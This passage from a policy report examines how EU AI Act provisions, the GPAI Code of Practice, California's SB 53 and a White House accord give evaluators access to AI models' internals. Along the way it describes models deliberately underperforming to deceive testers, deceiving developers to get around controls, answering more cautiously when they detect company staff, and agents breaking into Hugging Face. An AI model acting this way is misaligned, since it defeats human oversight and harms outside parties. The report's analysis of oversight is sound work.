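| Annex IV | The authorities | Test logs and signed test reports | The system's "general logic" and "the relevance of the different parameters" |

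The more plausible reading of Annex IV is that the developer must describe the important inputs and settings. The wording could also support a demand for a mechanistic account, since "parameters" in machine learning usually means the weights, but nobody can describe the relevance of each of the billions of weights in a language model. The developer could describe the "general logic" by explaining that the agent predicts text and was further trained to assess loans. That description would be accurate, but an official couldn't learn from it whether postcode affects the decisions.

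A developer could try to fill that gap with a circuit. But in the GPT-2 experiment, where Mahale based the statements on these provisions, other reasonable settings often led to a different statement.

Article 14 requires developers to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, override its outputs and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. This is a sensible concern, since in the apartment-price experiments, seeing how a model worked made people worse at catching some of its errors. But the article doesn't require developers to test whether their interpretation tools help overseers notice mistakes.

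Outside authorities have limited access to the internals of high-risk systems. In the version of the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 74 lets national authorities see a system's source code only if they need it to check compliance and have either exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. Source code is less informative for a neural network than for ordinary software, because most of what the network has learned is in its weights.

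### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The wording does not require or exclude methods that examine a model's internals.

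The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains in more detail how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. But under *Article 55*, developers that neither follow an approved code nor meet a European standard must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

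The Code of Practice's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous, all of which measure behaviour. The examples also include model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw. Investigators can study either the behaviour or the internal workings of these models.

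Developers who sign the Code also agree to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. The Code lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risk. One way it suggests to make an evaluation more valid is to use reasoning traces that represent a model's "inner workings". But written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer, so a developer would first have to show that the traces do represent those workings.

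Under the Code, the decision to release a model depends mainly on its capabilities. Developers must define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add its tendencies or other measures. Behavioural tests are well suited to showing that a model has reached a dangerous tier. But the Code also requires developers to consider the risk of losing control of a model, including through deception or misaligned goals. A capability tier addresses this risk only indirectly, by showing that a model is too weak to do much damage whatever its goals are.

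Before release, independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. A developer can go ahead without them if the new model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators should get access to activations "as appropriate", along with the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, it provides for free access to the model and its written reasoning, but doesn't list activations.

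The Code defines "appropriate" only as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the proposal that Casper co-wrote, objects that this definition leaves unclear what access evaluators should get in practice. It reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. A developer could give them only a chat interface and argue that this was appropriate for the test.

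Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, criticises the discretion that developers have over what to disclose and how to justify it. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to credit the model with one it lacks. Martino Lena wants the Commission to list the points at which developers make such choices and require developers to explain each choice. The same list could cover evidence from a model's internals, where the choice of layer or threshold can change the result.

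### The Commission's power to look inside

The European Commission doesn't have to accept a developer's evidence. Article 92 of the EU AI Act (Commission's consolidated text) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts and fine a developer that refuses access. According to Martino Lena, it has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

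The article itself mentions programming interfaces, source code and other technical means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, allowing the Commission to request a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and permission to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. This access can be as broad as that of the developer's employees. Experts could presumably use it to fit probes, patch activations and steer the model, although the regulation doesn't name these methods.

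The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is particularly useful for internal evidence, because developers who could see the Commission's probes could train later models to pass them.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law, and the regulation doesn't limit the kind of evidence that can support one. An alarming probe result could help support the finding, but the Commission would still have to connect it to a legal duty the developer had failed to meet.

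These powers are less certain for models that a company hasn't released. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to inspect a model still in development. That would be a serious gap if the model could attack outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

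### California and the White House

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The summary must describe how far outside evaluators took part, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

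One kind of incident reportable under SB 53 is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Evidence from the model's internals could help a developer decide whether the model had deceived it or made a mistake. But the law doesn't require developers to look for such evidence or give outside evaluators a right to inspect a model's internals.

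According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, while the law gives public bodies some power to check their claims. Laws in New York and Illinois are similar. Singer and colleagues think California still needs a stronger system of independent evaluation.

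The US federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards exist. None of these deadlines covers the auditors' access to weights and activations.

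| Arrangement | Main evidence | Who produces it | Can outsiders inspect internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Model evaluations, risk estimates and monitoring | Developers and independent evaluators | Where "appropriate" |
| Article 92 | The Commission's own evaluation | The Commission or its experts | Yes, if the Commission requests it |
| SB 53 | Published safety plans, summaries of assessments and incident reports | Developers | The law gives no such right |
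| White House accord | Outside audits and internal controls | Companies and the auditors they hire | The announced deadlines don't cover this |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September 2026 plan for Anthropic would give outside evaluators more regular access than an occasional investigation does. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that they would have desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings about risks and incidents without Anthropic's editorial control, and could report what access they did not get. Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours. Ough is cautious about such promises because OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

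Governments might also send their own evaluators. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. These teams would not depend on a company's invitation, but they would still need its staff's help to understand its systems.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports several objections from people who work on audits. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that a million documents are no more useful to auditors than none, and that they mainly need access to people. But working alongside those people could make auditors reluctant to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might reduce the risk, but each new group would need time to learn how the company works.

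Anthropic would also keep the right to redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei promised not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but an outsider might find that hard to verify. Suppose an evaluator reports that a probe missed half of a model's deceptive answers. Anthropic might reasonably remove the details of the probe because people could use them to evade it, but other researchers couldn't check the result without them.

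Embedded evaluators may also see different model behaviour than the public does. Krywko describes research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones did not. Evaluators who use an employee's account could therefore get unusually careful answers without knowing why. To check for this, they could compare the model's activations with those from ordinary conversations, or run the same tests from an account that looks like a customer's.

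### Practical barriers to internal audits

An evaluator with a legal right to white-box access may still find that right hard to use, because each additional person with access to the weights is another possible source of a leak. The Code of Practice provides for limits on how many people have the least protected access to unreleased weights, background checks on those who might get it, and encryption when the weights are not in use. It also provides for deeper access for evaluators where appropriate. Secure rooms at the developer's offices, as Casper and colleagues propose, would protect the weights while allowing deeper access, but the developer would control the equipment that evaluators depend on.

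Trade secrets are easier to protect through confidentiality duties than by refusing access. The Commission's experts have to keep sensitive information confidential and maintain security procedures, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. This protects the developer, but the public can't check the experts' conclusions. SB 53 has a similar problem because developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, though they have to justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

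Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone with matching expertise for every role in the development team. The European Commission also has to consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer, or any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months. This check on independence is reasonable, but it could exclude many of the people who know most about interpretability, because some of the leading teams work for the developers. The Commission may have to choose a less specialised expert or accept one with ties to the industry.

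Internal analysis of large models can also require a lot of computation. GPT-2 small, the model in Mahale's study, has about 124 million weights. If the computation grew only in proportion to size, analysing a model with a trillion weights would take about 8,000 times as much. A regulator that wanted to check whether other reasonable settings gave the same result would need many such analyses. The Code calls for developers to give evaluators an adequate computing budget but sets no figure.

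Evaluators may also depend on tools that the developer built. Nobody can train a natural language autoencoder for a private model without access to its activations, so evaluators at Anthropic would probably start with the one Anthropic built. The company and its evaluators would then share any blind spots in the tool. The evaluators could reduce this risk by training flaws into copies of the model without telling the tool's builders, then checking whether the tool revealed them. This would take more access and time than reading the tool's output, but it would give the evaluators their own estimate of how often the tool fails.

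### Whether to require interpretability now

Amodei, Seth and Sankarapu all want more internal evidence but think it is too early to mandate it. In practice, the choice is whether to require some kind of internal finding now or to fund the research and allow developers and regulators to use the results.

A mandate would make outside scrutiny depend less on companies' goodwill. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release, then promised to embed outside evaluators a few days later. Both decisions may have been in good faith, but a regulator can't rely on either. A mandate would also give companies a reason to pay for better tools and train more auditors. Without one, they might improve the methods they find useful and neglect those that outsiders need.

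But a law can't easily require something that nobody knows how to measure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This was one reason for the amendment that postponed the rules by 16 months for systems such as those used in credit assessment. Standards for interpretability would be harder to write, because researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation good. Lan and colleagues argue that nobody should adopt or trust an auditing system for the field until people have tested and refined it in practice.

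A badly designed mandate could also do lasting harm by creating the false assurance that Seth and Sankarapu warn about. Singer and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for AI policy in general, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this dilemma by requiring access without requiring a particular result. For example, a law could require the developer of the bank's agent to let an approved auditor examine the agent's activations, and to keep an earlier version of the model for comparison. The auditor would have to publish how often its methods found deliberately planted flaws. If the methods were poor, the regulator would have spent money on an uninformative audit, but it wouldn't have approved a dangerous system because of a good score. The Commission can already demand most of this access,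 but only when it opens an evaluation.

Internal evidence could also become more important under existing rules. The Code of Practice requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research. If internal methods began to find dangerous flaws that the best tests missed, developers would find it hard to justify leaving those methods out. The Code's standard of reproducibility would not be a sufficient safeguard, because it concerns consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, and each of Mahale's conflicting circuits could meet it. The Code also suggests repeating an evaluation under different conditions and varying its individual parts, which is a better safeguard.

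The evidence so far favours mandatory access, public funding for independent tools, and permission to submit internal findings with their known error rates. It doesn't yet support requiring any particular internal finding for approval. Regulators could reconsider if independent auditors, using methods fixed in advance, repeatedly found planted flaws in large models that well-equipped behavioural testers had missed.
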